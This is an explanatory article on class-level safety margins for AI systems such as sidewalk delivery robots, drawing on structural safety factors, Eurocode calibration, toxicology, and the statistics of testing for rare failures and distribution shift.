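# Class-level safety margins for AI systems whose failures affect third parties

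## What is a class-level safety margin, and whom does it protect?

A class-level safety margin is a reserve of distance, time, strength or capability that a standard requires of every system in a defined class, regardless of what is known about any individual system. Structural engineers, traffic authorities, machine builders and aviation regulators have long used such margins. Whether they suit artificial intelligence is a newer question, which arises because some AI systems now operate among people who never chose to be near them, and because the makers of these systems cannot easily say how often they will fail.

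Suppose a city requires any delivery robot that weighs more than 40 kg and can travel faster than 8 km/h to stay two metres away from every pedestrian on the pavement. The distance is the same whatever the maker's test record, even if there is none. This rule is hypothetical, but real laws contain similar elements. Under the Code of the District of Columbia's *Personal delivery device operation*, a robot may use the pavement only if it weighs less than 50 pounds without cargo and goes no faster than 10 miles per hour. Some places also set distances, though not from pedestrians. The Auburn Municipal Code requires at least 50 feet between delivery robots, and the test rules of San Francisco Public Works require a human operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot.

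The two metres are a *safety margin*, the difference between the condition in which a system operates (two metres away) and the condition in which harm occurs (contact). *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the minimum spacing between aircraft as an example. A *safety factor* expresses the reserve as a ratio. Engineers who build a bridge with a safety factor of 2 calculate that it can carry twice the greatest load it will bear in practice. A robot that needs 0.8 metres to stop and keeps two metres away from a pedestrian has a safety factor of 2.5. If wet leaves double its stopping distance to 1.6 metres, the margin is still two metres, but the safety factor drops to 1.25.

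The robot's *failure distribution* is the set of probabilities of each kind and degree of failure under stated conditions of use. It would include how often the robot overlooks a pedestrian, how often it brakes late, and how fast it is still moving when it does, in both rain and sunshine. Such a robot is typically a *learned system*, meaning that its behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules its designers wrote. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system trained to tell bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, a rule no engineer had written.

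A *risk class* is a category defined by observable features, here mass and top speed, and a standard sets requirements for each class. Legislators have set very different boundaries. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* gives the weight limit as 550 pounds in Pennsylvania and 120 in Washington state. Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, which deliver restaurant meals, use machines of 100 and 161 pounds respectively, according to World Journal's *San José Plans to Allow Delivery Robots on the Road* (2026, in Chinese). A Coco robot is too heavy for the District of Columbia's class but light enough for Washington state's. A Serve robot is too heavy for both, and both robots are light enough for Pennsylvania's.

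Speed seems to predict harm better than mass does. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility device into crash-test dummies at weights of 60 kg and 133 kg. At 3.1 metres per second, about 7 miles per hour, they estimated that a small child had a 32% chance of serious chest injury at the lower weight and 51% at the higher. At 1.5 metres per second, they found no significant risk of such an injury at either weight. In their simulations of head injuries, extra mass made little difference once a robot weighed more than 20 kg, or 44 pounds, which is below every weight limit mentioned above. The District's speed limit of 10 miles per hour, about 4.5 metres per second, is faster than anything they tested. On this evidence, the speed limits in these laws matter more than the weight limits. The evidence is thin, since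 the tests used one child dummy and one adult dummy, and the conclusion applies only to injuries from the impact itself. When a dummy then fell to the ground, the risk of serious head injury was about as high after slow collisions as after fast ones.

The pedestrian in the example is a *third party*, meaning a person exposed to a system's failures who does not operate or use it and has not agreed to the risk. The customer waiting for dinner is not a third party because they are using the system, but they become one when they walk to work the next morning.

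### Three ways to demand safety

A city that wants to protect pedestrians can calculate a separate margin for each model of robot, set one margin for the whole class, or prescribe how makers develop their robots. Each option requires the city to know different things.

To calculate an individual margin, the regulator starts from a *target failure rate*, the highest rate of dangerous failure that the standard allows. Let p(d) be the probability per hour of operation that this particular robot model strikes a pedestrian when instructed to keep a distance d. The required distance is the smallest d for which p(d) is no higher than the target, so a more reliable robot can be given a shorter distance. But the regulator must know p(d) for the pavements where the robot will drive and the software it now runs.

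Makers do have relevant data. In March 2026 a Coco robot shattered a bus shelter in Chicago, two days after a Serve robot had shattered another. Coco's head of safety said this was the company's first collision with such a structure in more than one million miles of deliveries, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. That figure is useful, but it counts only collisions with structures. It doesn't give a rate for pedestrians or show how the rate would change with distance. Such records also go out of date. After one bus-shelter crash, the company involved said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the wall, according to the AI Incident Database's *sidewalk users* entries. It then updated its perception software and hardware, so the earlier miles were driven by a somewhat different robot.

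A class-level margin requires less knowledge of the individual robot. The regulator needs to know the robot's class, which it can establish by weighing the robot and testing its speed, and how severe the harm is when a robot of that class hits someone. Paez-Granados and Billard's percentages describe this harm. They are probabilities of injury given a collision, so they hold however often a robot collides. The regulator still needs some view of how poorly robots in the class might see or brake, because otherwise it would have no reason to choose a margin of two metres over one. But it forms that view once for the whole class and does not revise it for each maker.

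A required development procedure may contain no distance at all. The National Academies list the usual steps of a functional safety assessment, the process by which engineers of safety-critical systems look for dangers and deal with them:

- identify the hazards;
- estimate how likely and how serious each one is;
- develop mitigations;
- write down safety requirements;
- design the system to meet them;
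- verify and validate the result;
- monitor and maintain the system in use;
- document the whole process and, in some sectors, obtain certification.

Here the regulator must be able to judge whether a maker carried out these steps competently, and must have some reason to believe that makers who do so end up with safe products. Another question is who decides how safe a product must be. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, the developer prepares a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe for a given use. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard also lets the developer define what "safe" means.

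Real regimes mix these approaches. South Korea opened its pavements to robots in November 2023. According to a blog summary of the law, *The utilization of outdoor mobile robots for delivery* (2023), the class rules allow robots of up to 500 kg and 80 cm across, with a speed limit of 5 to 15 km/h depending on weight. Each operator also needs a safety certificate, which a designated body issues after evaluating 16 criteria, including dynamic stability, speed control and remote operation.

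### Risk and uncertainty

A calculated margin requires known probabilities. Decision theorists distinguish decisions under *risk* from decisions under *uncertainty*. As Hansson explains, the decision-maker in a decision under risk, such as a bet at the roulette table, knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes. In a decision under uncertainty, such as a choice between two dinner parties, the decision-maker does not know the probabilities, or knows them too imprecisely, and may not even know all the possible outcomes.

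Hansson adds that outside casinos and textbooks, almost nothing is strictly a matter of risk. Engineers who treat a problem as purely a matter of risk choose to simplify it, often for good reasons. A robot maker that has run thousands of identical wheel motors knows roughly how often they break. It has far less evidence about how people will behave around a new robot, such as whether teenagers will step in front of it for fun. Hansson gives the example of drivers who drove faster or braked later when their cars had better brakes, which a test of the brakes alone would not have revealed.

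(The word has another common meaning. In many safety standards "risk" is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a system can present a high risk in that sense whether or not anyone knows the probability well.)

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, apply the distinction to learned systems. Training typically selects the model with the lowest average error on a set of examples. This also keeps errors low in use, provided that the examples come from the same distribution as the situations the model will meet. Whether they do is often uncertain. Varshney and Alemzadeh represent this uncertainty with a parameter θ, which stands for the different ways the world might differ from the training data. If R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h when θ is true, and R\*(θ) is the loss of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen, then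 a cautious designer picks h to keep one of these two quantities small:

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. Both bound how much worse the model can do than the best available one in the worst case considered. The designer still has to choose which values of θ to consider, so the calculation excludes any kind of situation that nobody thought of.

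Not everyone accepts the distinction. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists believe probabilities can capture all uncertainty. On that view, a regulator with no data about a robot can still state odds and revise them as evidence comes in. The distinction still matters in practice, because one bad week should change a guess a great deal but barely change an estimate based on ten million hours of operation, even if the two started as the same number.

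Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder whose analysis finds the chance of sinking so small that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. The lifeboats are a reserve against errors in the calculation, which the calculation itself cannot be expected to account for. This is a persuasive reason to have a reserve, but it gives little guidance on how large the reserve should be, since the possibility of error could equally justify a second set of lifeboats.

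### Why third parties change the problem

A restaurant that hires delivery robots can ask for test results, negotiate a lower price or go to a competitor, but a pedestrian can do none of these things. Coco's robots arrived in Chicago in December 2024 and Serve's in September 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). CBS News found that both companies track safety issues themselves and that their permits require them to report injuries to the city. ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes* reports that a resident started a petition for the city to pause the programme and release more safety data. In Glendale, California, a councillor complained that no one had asked the city's permission to use its pavements for the business, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* (2026).

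Pedestrians can step aside, though the Chicago petitioner says that they often step into the street to do so. Stepping aside is harder for some people than for others. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites earlier research in which a delivery robot blocked a dropped kerb and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road.

Third parties have more influence as voters. Toronto has kept robots off its pavements since 2021, and Chicago has banned them from two small areas. Relations between cities and robot companies are not always hostile. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that complaints are rare in Santa Monica and that pavement-robot companies have shared data with cities more willingly than robotaxi companies have. But these dealings are between companies and officials, and the person walking past the robot has no part in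 them and usually never sees the data.

Overall figures can also hide increased harm to third parties. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. A single failure rate for a robot could hide a similar shift in risk, for example from drivers, who no longer have delivery cars in front of them, to people on foot. Whether that shift is acceptable depends on what the public is owed, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

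A rule that outsiders can check is useful to third parties in a way that a maker's private estimate is not, even when the estimate is accurate. A passer-by with a phone can film a robot half a metre from a pushchair, and a police officer can measure its speed. Nobody on the pavement can observe a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, so to rely on that figure they have to trust the maker's records, choice of test conditions and arithmetic. The passer-by can check only whether the robot obeys the rule, and judging whether two metres is enough takes crash data. The distance also guards only against collisions. A robot that stops two metres from a wheelchair user complies with the rule even if it is blocking the only dropped kerb.

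## How do engineers set one margin for many different systems?

Structural engineers cannot test every finished bridge to collapse, so building codes specify in advance how much stronger than its load any bridge must be. Early codes used a single safety factor for each material. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, traces the British factor for reinforcing steel, which was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, when the war made steel scarce, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for parts in bending and 1.8 for parts in tension. After the war, engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. Codes adjusted such factors gradually until society accepted the resulting level of safety.

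### The partial-factor method

A single safety factor applies the same margin to loads that engineers can predict well and loads that they cannot. A bridge's own weight hardly differs from the plans, whereas the heaviest snowfall of the next fifty years may be far above the average. In the 1960s engineers increasingly described such variation with probabilities, but they thought a full probabilistic calculation too complicated for everyday work. Their compromise was the *partial-factor method*, which applies separate factors to separate sources of uncertainty. It is the default in the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design.

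Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a simplified version with one load, S, and one resistance, R, which is the load that the structure can bear:

1. The engineer picks a *characteristic value* of the load, typically the 95% quantile, which the load has only a 5% chance of exceeding.
2. The engineer picks a characteristic value of the resistance, typically the 5% quantile, so that 95% of such structures are stronger.
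3. The engineer multiplies the load by a factor γS and divides the resistance by a factor γR. Both factors are at least 1.
4. The structure passes if S·γS ≤ R/γR.

Safety factors can allow for errors in measurement and in the engineer's model. They can also depend on how much people will be in or around the structure, so they can account for passers-by as well as occupants.

Suppose a beam carries a floor that weighs 40 kilonewtons (about four tonnes), and people and furniture may add another 30. *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee, gives the Eurocodes' usual factors as 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones. The beam must withstand a design load of 1.35 × 40 + 1.50 × 30 = 99 kilonewtons. The factor on strength is 1.3 for timber and 1.0 for steel, so a timber beam needs a characteristic strength of about 129 kilonewtons,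 while a steel beam needs 99.

The gap between timber and steel is even wider for average strength. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) gives a standard deviation of 20% of the mean for timber's strength and 5% for steel's. The characteristic strength is 71% of the mean for timber and 83% for steel. If the unfactored load is 70 kilonewtons and the design only just passes, a timber beam of average strength could carry about 182 kilonewtons and a steel one about 119. The steel factor can be as low as 1.0 because only about one piece in 10,000 is weaker than the characteristic value. To work this out, the engineer needs to know the material and the building's use, but not how often the supplier's earlier beams broke.

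### Measuring the distance to failure

A factor on its own does not reveal how likely failure is. For that, engineers calculate a *reliability index*, β. If the load and the resistance are independent and both follow normal distributions, the margin R − S also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is μR − μS, the mean resistance minus the mean load, and its standard deviation is √(σR² + σS²). The structure fails when the margin falls below zero. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and that point:

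β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

For a normal distribution, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For other distributions, engineers calculate the failure probability first and convert it into β. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives 10^(−β) as a rough approximation of the failure probability for β between 1 and 4.

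Take two structures with the same average load and the same average strength:

| | Structure A | Structure B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Mean strength | 150 | 150 |
| Standard deviation of load | 10 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 10 | 30 |
| Safety factor (ratio of means) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety margin (difference of means) | 50 | 50 |
| β | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Probability of failure | 0.0002 | 0.08 |

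Structure A has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing and structure B about a 1 in 12 chance. Both have the same safety factor and the same margin, so an inspector who knew only those two numbers could not tell the structures apart. Lacasse (2022), of the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, made the same point in a lecture on landslides. Codes and standards require the same factor whether engineers know a slope's soil well or poorly, which she called "not logical". She added that a factor of 1.5 gives people the impression that no uncertainty remains.

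Partial factors remove part of this problem, because the characteristic values already reflect how much the load and the strength vary. For structure A, the 95% quantile of load is about 116 and the 5% quantile of strength is about 134, so it passes if the product of γS and γR is no more than 1.15. For structure B, the load quantile is about 133 and the strength quantile is about 101. It fails even with no added reserve, because an unusually weak specimen could not carry an unusually heavy load.

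### From a target to a factor

Code writers can also run the calculation backwards, from the reliability they want to the factor that should produce it. Vrouwenvelder gives a simple method for normally distributed variables. Let V be the standard deviation of a material's strength divided by its mean μ, and let α, a number between −1 and 1, express how much the uncertainty about strength contributes to the risk of failure. The strength that the designer may count on is

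design value = μ(1 − αβV)

and the characteristic value, at the 5% quantile, is

characteristic value = μ(1 − 1.64V)

The partial factor for strength is the characteristic value divided by the design value. If the coefficient of variation V is 0.05, the sensitivity factor α is 0.8 and the target reliability index β is 3.8, the factor is 1.08. If V is 0.15, it rises to 1.39. More variable materials get a larger factor, applied to a characteristic value that is already lower.

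The Eurocodes make the target depend on what would happen if the structure collapsed. The standard target for a working life of fifty years is β = 3.8. It rises to 4.3 where the consequences would be severe and drops to 3.3 where they would be slight. For the material with V = 0.15, the formula gives these results:

| Consequences of failure | Target β | Failure probability over 50 years | Factor on strength |
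|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,000 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary | 3.8 | about 1 in 14,000 | 1.39 |
| High | 4.3 | about 1 in 120,000 | 1.56 |

Reducing the probability of failure sixtyfold thus takes only about 25% more strength, because the normal distribution has very thin tails. If very weak specimens are more common than a normal distribution implies, the same 25% reduces the probability of failure by much less.

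The second generation of the Eurocodes adds a class at each end, giving five *consequence classes* from CC0 to CC4. Engineers may use other rules instead of the Eurocodes for CC0, the lowest. National authorities set the target reliability. According to Formichi, they should consider the possible deaths, injuries and economic losses, how the structure would fail, the public's aversion to failure and the cost of reducing the risk. Formichi does not list the particular builder's record. How the structure would fail matters because a ductile beam, unlike a brittle one, sags before it breaks, which gives people time to leave.

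Vrouwenvelder is critical of how the targets came about. In theory, code writers should look for the lowest total of the building cost and the expected cost of failure:

total cost = building cost + probability of failure × cost of failure

Under this approach, the target would be higher where extra safety is cheap, but the Eurocode targets Vrouwenvelder discusses do not depend on the cost of safety. It is also unclear from the code whether the figure of 3.8 was based on economics or on the protection of human life. Vrouwenvelder concludes that code writers have not solved the problem.

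### One set of factors for many structures

The formula above yields a factor for one material under one kind of load. A code needs a short list of factors that works for houses, warehouses and bridges alike, and its writers find such a list by *calibration*. They assemble a set of typical structures, weight each by how common it is, and design each one on paper so that it only just satisfies the code. Then they calculate β for every design and adjust the factors to bring the results close to the target. A common way of doing this is to minimise the weighted sum of squared deviations:

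Σ w × (β − target β)²

Here w is the weight of each structure, and the sum runs over all the structures in the set.

Köhler and colleagues examined 810 such designs, covering nine combinations of material and type of failure, to see how well the existing Eurocode factors perform. With the usual factors of 1.35 and 1.50, the weighted average of β was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. Concrete in bending made up 40% of the weighting, and aluminium in bending less than 2%. Values for individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000 over fifty years, even though all the designs meet the same code. Teichgräber explains that the method achieves its target only on average across the whole set.

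One source of this scatter is that the code applies the same factor of 1.50 to wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture, although engineers can predict some of these much better than others. Köhler and colleagues therefore calculated a separate factor for each:

| Load | Current factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.35 |
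| People, furniture and other imposed loads | 1.50 | 1.60 |

Splitting one category of load into three, which Köhler and colleagues consider a moderate complication, reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between materials, which their new factors did not address.

The Eurocodes nevertheless kept 1.35 and 1.50. According to Formichi's presentation, *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, gave three reasons for caution about such a jump: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record of existing structures shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*, a conference paper, points out that one such consequence can be a shift in market share from one building material to another.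 *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion about targets and factors as still under way.

The argument from the track record is a serious one. If the worst designs really had a 1 in 120 chance of failing over fifty years, roughly 1 in 300 should have failed during the twenty years or so that engineers have used the Eurocodes. Different countries apply three versions of the load rules, which give different average reliability, and Köhler and colleagues report no evidence that any of them has led to more failures. The worst combinations may be rare, and the calculation may also be too pessimistic, because the standard models of wind and traffic tend to exaggerate the load. Teichgräber calls this kind of unstated reserve "hidden safety". The method also checks one element at a time, so a beam that fails in the calculation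 would not necessarily bring down a real building, where neighbouring beams may take over its load.

Calibration is also partly circular, because the target for a new calibration is often the average reliability of the structures engineers already build. Ditlevsen, in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* (1997), considered this the only practicable and politically reasonable choice at the time. So the modern calculation makes the reserve more even, but its overall size still comes largely from the kind of trial and error that gave British steel its factor of 1.7.

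### Driving and toxicology

Some margins require none of this calculation. Clausen and Cantwell discuss the rule that a driver on the highway should stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. The rule is the same however good the driver's reactions or the car's brakes are. Drivers can follow it by counting, and because it specifies a time, the distance grows with speed.

Clausen and Cantwell suggest that a two-second gap would leave too little room for slow reactions, while three seconds is safe enough that four would add needless delay. A rule of 2.9999 seconds might be just as good in theory, but nobody could use it. The three-second rule therefore combines some knowledge about people and brakes with a judgement about how much delay is worth accepting for more safety. Clausen and Cantwell suspect that a careful calculation might also arrive at three seconds, but they see little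 point in doing one for a rule that works.

Toxicologists use fixed factors in a more systematic way. They start with the highest dose at which an animal study found no harmful effect, and divide it by a product of up to five factors:

- a factor for differences between animals and humans, commonly 10;
- a factor for sensitive people, such as pregnant women, also commonly 10 but sometimes as low as 1;
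- a factor, normally below 10, for inferring long-term effects from studies that lasted 14 or 90 days rather than about two years;
- a factor between 1 and 100 for gaps in the data;
- a factor for anything else that experts consider relevant, normally below 10.

The result is a dose that is supposed to be unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. Clausen and Cantwell point out that "unlikely" and "appreciable" involve value judgements, even though toxicologists usually present the calculation as science. They also question whether a factor can always shrink as knowledge improves. If a new study shows that humans are much more sensitive than rats to a substance, the factor of 10 between the species may have to grow.

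Clausen and Cantwell use a fictional example to show that dividing by a fixed safety factor can be less cautious than it looks. Researchers study a substance that causes blindness in rats and find no effect at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They divide by 10 to allow for the difference between rats and humans, so any dose below 0.4 counts as safe. But the highest harmless dose for rats could be anywhere between 2 and 7.3, with 95% confidence. A second study finds that humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats, also with 95% confidence. Combining the two results, the highest harmless dose for humans is between 2/13, or about 0.15 (the paper prints 0.148), and 7.3/0.22, or about 33, with at least 90% confidence. A dose of 0.3 would therefore satisfy the rule even though the data don't rule out that it blinds people.

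The numbers are invented, so they show that this can happen but not how often. In the same example, the true limit could just as well be 80 times higher than the rule allows. A toxicologist would also normally divide by another 10 to protect sensitive people, which gives 0.04, well below 0.15. But if that factor also has to cover uncertainty about the difference between rats and humans, it gives sensitive people less protection. The example also shows a weakness of fixed factors, which don't change with the quality of the evidence. If the researchers had tested fewer rats, their statistical interval would have been wider, but the factor of 10 would have stayed the same unless someone thought to add another factor.

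### Does a margin need a probability?

Some engineers have concluded from problems like these that probabilities should replace safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper on structural safety, argues this without qualification. Because strength and load both vary, their ratio has a distribution, and a single safety factor gives only a rough idea of where that distribution lies. The paper concludes that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. Ditlevsen saw an urgent need for a standard probabilistic code, partly because existing safety factors produced such uneven reliability. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, takes a milder view, arguing that safety factors are much easier to understand in a probabilistic context.

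Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing the effects of safety measures. In most applications, however, there is too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for the mistake of treating all decisions as if the odds were known, like a gambler who dresses for the casino when real life is more like an expedition into an unknown jungle.

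Ditlevsen's results lend this view some support. He compared different ways of writing a probabilistic code and found that designs with equal reliability under one did not have equal reliability under another. He also calculated how costly a collapse would have to be for the target reliability to be the best economic choice, and two about equally defensible codes could give costs that differed by several orders of magnitude. This is why he wanted engineers to agree on one standard code. But if they have to agree on a convention before they can state a probability, that probability is useful mainly for comparing structures and is a much weaker guide to how often they will collapse. Vrouwenvelder accepts something similar when he treats these probabilities as degrees of belief, arguing that engineers usually lack the data to read them as frequencies.

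A defender of probabilities can reply that margins only conceal them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the Bayesian ideal behind this reply, in which a rational person assigns a definite probability to every statement about the world. Suppose an engineer spends £10,000 to strengthen a footbridge, which rules out a type of collapse that would cost £50 million. The expense is worthwhile only if the probability of that collapse without the work is at least 10,000/50,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. The engineer who orders the work acts as if the probability is at least that high, and it would surely be better to say so openly, so that others can dispute it.

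Clausen and Cantwell concede that safety factors encode beliefs about the world as well as trade-offs between values. But they also describe the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, which allows a rational person to work with a set of probabilities. Levi's decision-maker first keeps every option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. If several remain, the decision-maker chooses the one whose worst expected result is least bad.

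Suppose the engineer can say only that the chance of collapse is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Leaving the bridge alone then has an expected cost of between £500 and £50,000, while strengthening it costs £10,000 whatever the probability. Each option is best for some probabilities in the range, so both pass the first step. The second step favours strengthening, because its highest expected cost is £10,000, compared with £50,000 for leaving the bridge alone. The engineer needs to claim only that they cannot rule out a probability above 1 in 5,000, which is much easier to defend than claiming that the probability is that high. Evidence can still overturn this claim. If tests brought the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, leaving the bridge alone would have an expected cost of at most £5,000, and strengthening it would no longer pay.

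The objection is therefore partly right, because the size of a margin does depend on some judgement about probability. But a range can be enough, in which case its upper end mostly determines the margin. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposes a similar compromise, combining a permissible level of risk, which engineers state as a probability, with an uncertainty factor that covers what they do not know.

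Neither approach handles a danger that nobody has thought of. Engineers have no range of probabilities to start from, and a larger factor helps only if the danger resembles an overload. A beam with a 50% reserve survives a party with 40% more guests than planned, but it may not survive a gas explosion that knocks out the column beneath it. Mistakes in design and construction are another gap, since the Eurocode targets expressly make no allowance for gross human error. Vrouwenvelder notes that engineers deal with such errors through quality assurance and with overlooked dangers through *robustness*, the requirement that local damage from any cause should not spread until the whole structure collapses.

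Generous factors may still have absorbed many errors that no calculation included, so trimming them to match the known uncertainties could be risky. Köhler and colleagues' recalibration would lower the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19, so a structure that carries mostly its own weight would lose some of its reserve. It would still be safe enough by their model. But the good record of existing buildings comes from structures that had the larger reserve, and nobody knows how many builders' mistakes that reserve has made up for.

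## Why is the failure distribution of a learned system so hard to fix?

A regulator will find it hard to calculate a margin for a learned system because the system's most dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in an affordable test, and their rate can change after the test. Builders have an easier time with steel because they can break samples to measure how much its strength varies, and next year's steel will be much like this year's.

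### How long would a test have to be?

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing dangerously in every hour of operation, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs a test so long that a system with a rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

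(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), so the condition becomes

n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free test | Running time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million hours | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per hour. Testing a system against that target takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives 115,000 years for one copy because it counts about one billion hours. By the formula above, a failure-free test of that length gives only 63% confidence. If one failure occurs, the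 tester needs about 4.7/p hours in total rather than 3/p.

Modest claims are much easier to support. A company whose delivery robots have covered a million miles without hitting a pedestrian can claim, with 95% confidence, that they hit fewer than three per million miles. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even a target of one failure in a thousand takes a lot of care. The tester must randomly sample situations in proportion to how often the system will meet them, reproduce the real environment, and judge every outcome correctly.

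Software engineers have long known about these limits. Littlewood and Strigini submitted their classic analysis, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, in 1990, after discussions about requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found that neither testing nor arguments from good engineering practice could demonstrate failure rates that low. Combining several kinds of evidence allowed engineers to demonstrate higher dependability, but not enough to meet such requirements.

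Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected two popular ways around it. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, which still takes far too much testing. The other is to run separately written programs side by side. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the system fails once in 10 billion hours, and 300,000 hours of testing per program would seem to be enough. But if one in 1,000 of the first program's failures coincides with a failure of the second, the system fails once in 100 million hours, 100 times as often. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that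 experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in a study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the study's finding that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as those drivers. Showing that it is 20% safer would take about five billion miles, allowing for the deaths that would probably occur along the way. A large fleet can eventually drive 275 million miles, but some developers aim for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. By the same formula, showing that with the same confidence would take 27.5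 billion miles without a fatality.

The car industry already makes calculations of this kind for simpler systems. ISO 21448 is a standard for hazards that arise even when no part has broken. Under it, the maker of an automatic emergency brake can take the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, add a safety factor, and calculate how far the car must be driven without needless braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same calculation gives infeasibly long distances for more automated cars. It quotes a draft standard which suggests that about as much test driving as for today's driver-assistance systems "seems appropriate" for the next level of automation. That amount seems to be based on what is practicable rather than on a target failure rate. The paper also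 reviews proposals for shortening road tests and finds that all have gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

### Why doesn't the rate stay put?

So far we have treated p as a constant, but a learned system's failure rate is an average over the situations it encounters. Suppose a delivery robot fails to detect a pedestrian once per million miles in dry weather and 100 times per million miles in rain. If it drives 5% of its miles in rain, its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 per million miles. In a city where it drives 40% of its miles in rain, the same robot has a rate of about 41 per million miles.

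This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and those it receives in use. The simplest example in Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* is a car trained only on dry days that performs poorly in the rain. Adding data from rainy days doesn't fully solve the problem. A road still damp after rain falls between the two sets of data, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A frozen road falls outside both. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in high-visibility yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

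Software updates also change the failure rate, even if the streets stay the same. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day needs almost four years to cover 275 million miles, and few makers would leave their software unchanged for that long. As with the delivery robot that hit a bus shelter, the fleet would have driven many of those miles on older software, and an assessor cannot assume that the new software is better. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

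Some failures are severe but so rare that they are missing from the record. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets will probably never see the grand prize, which has odds of 1 in 292 million. Road traffic poses a harder problem because it has many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, equally harmful, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles, so a fleet that drives a million miles meets about 100 of them, nearly all different. If its engineers fix all 100 problems, about 99% of the risk remains.

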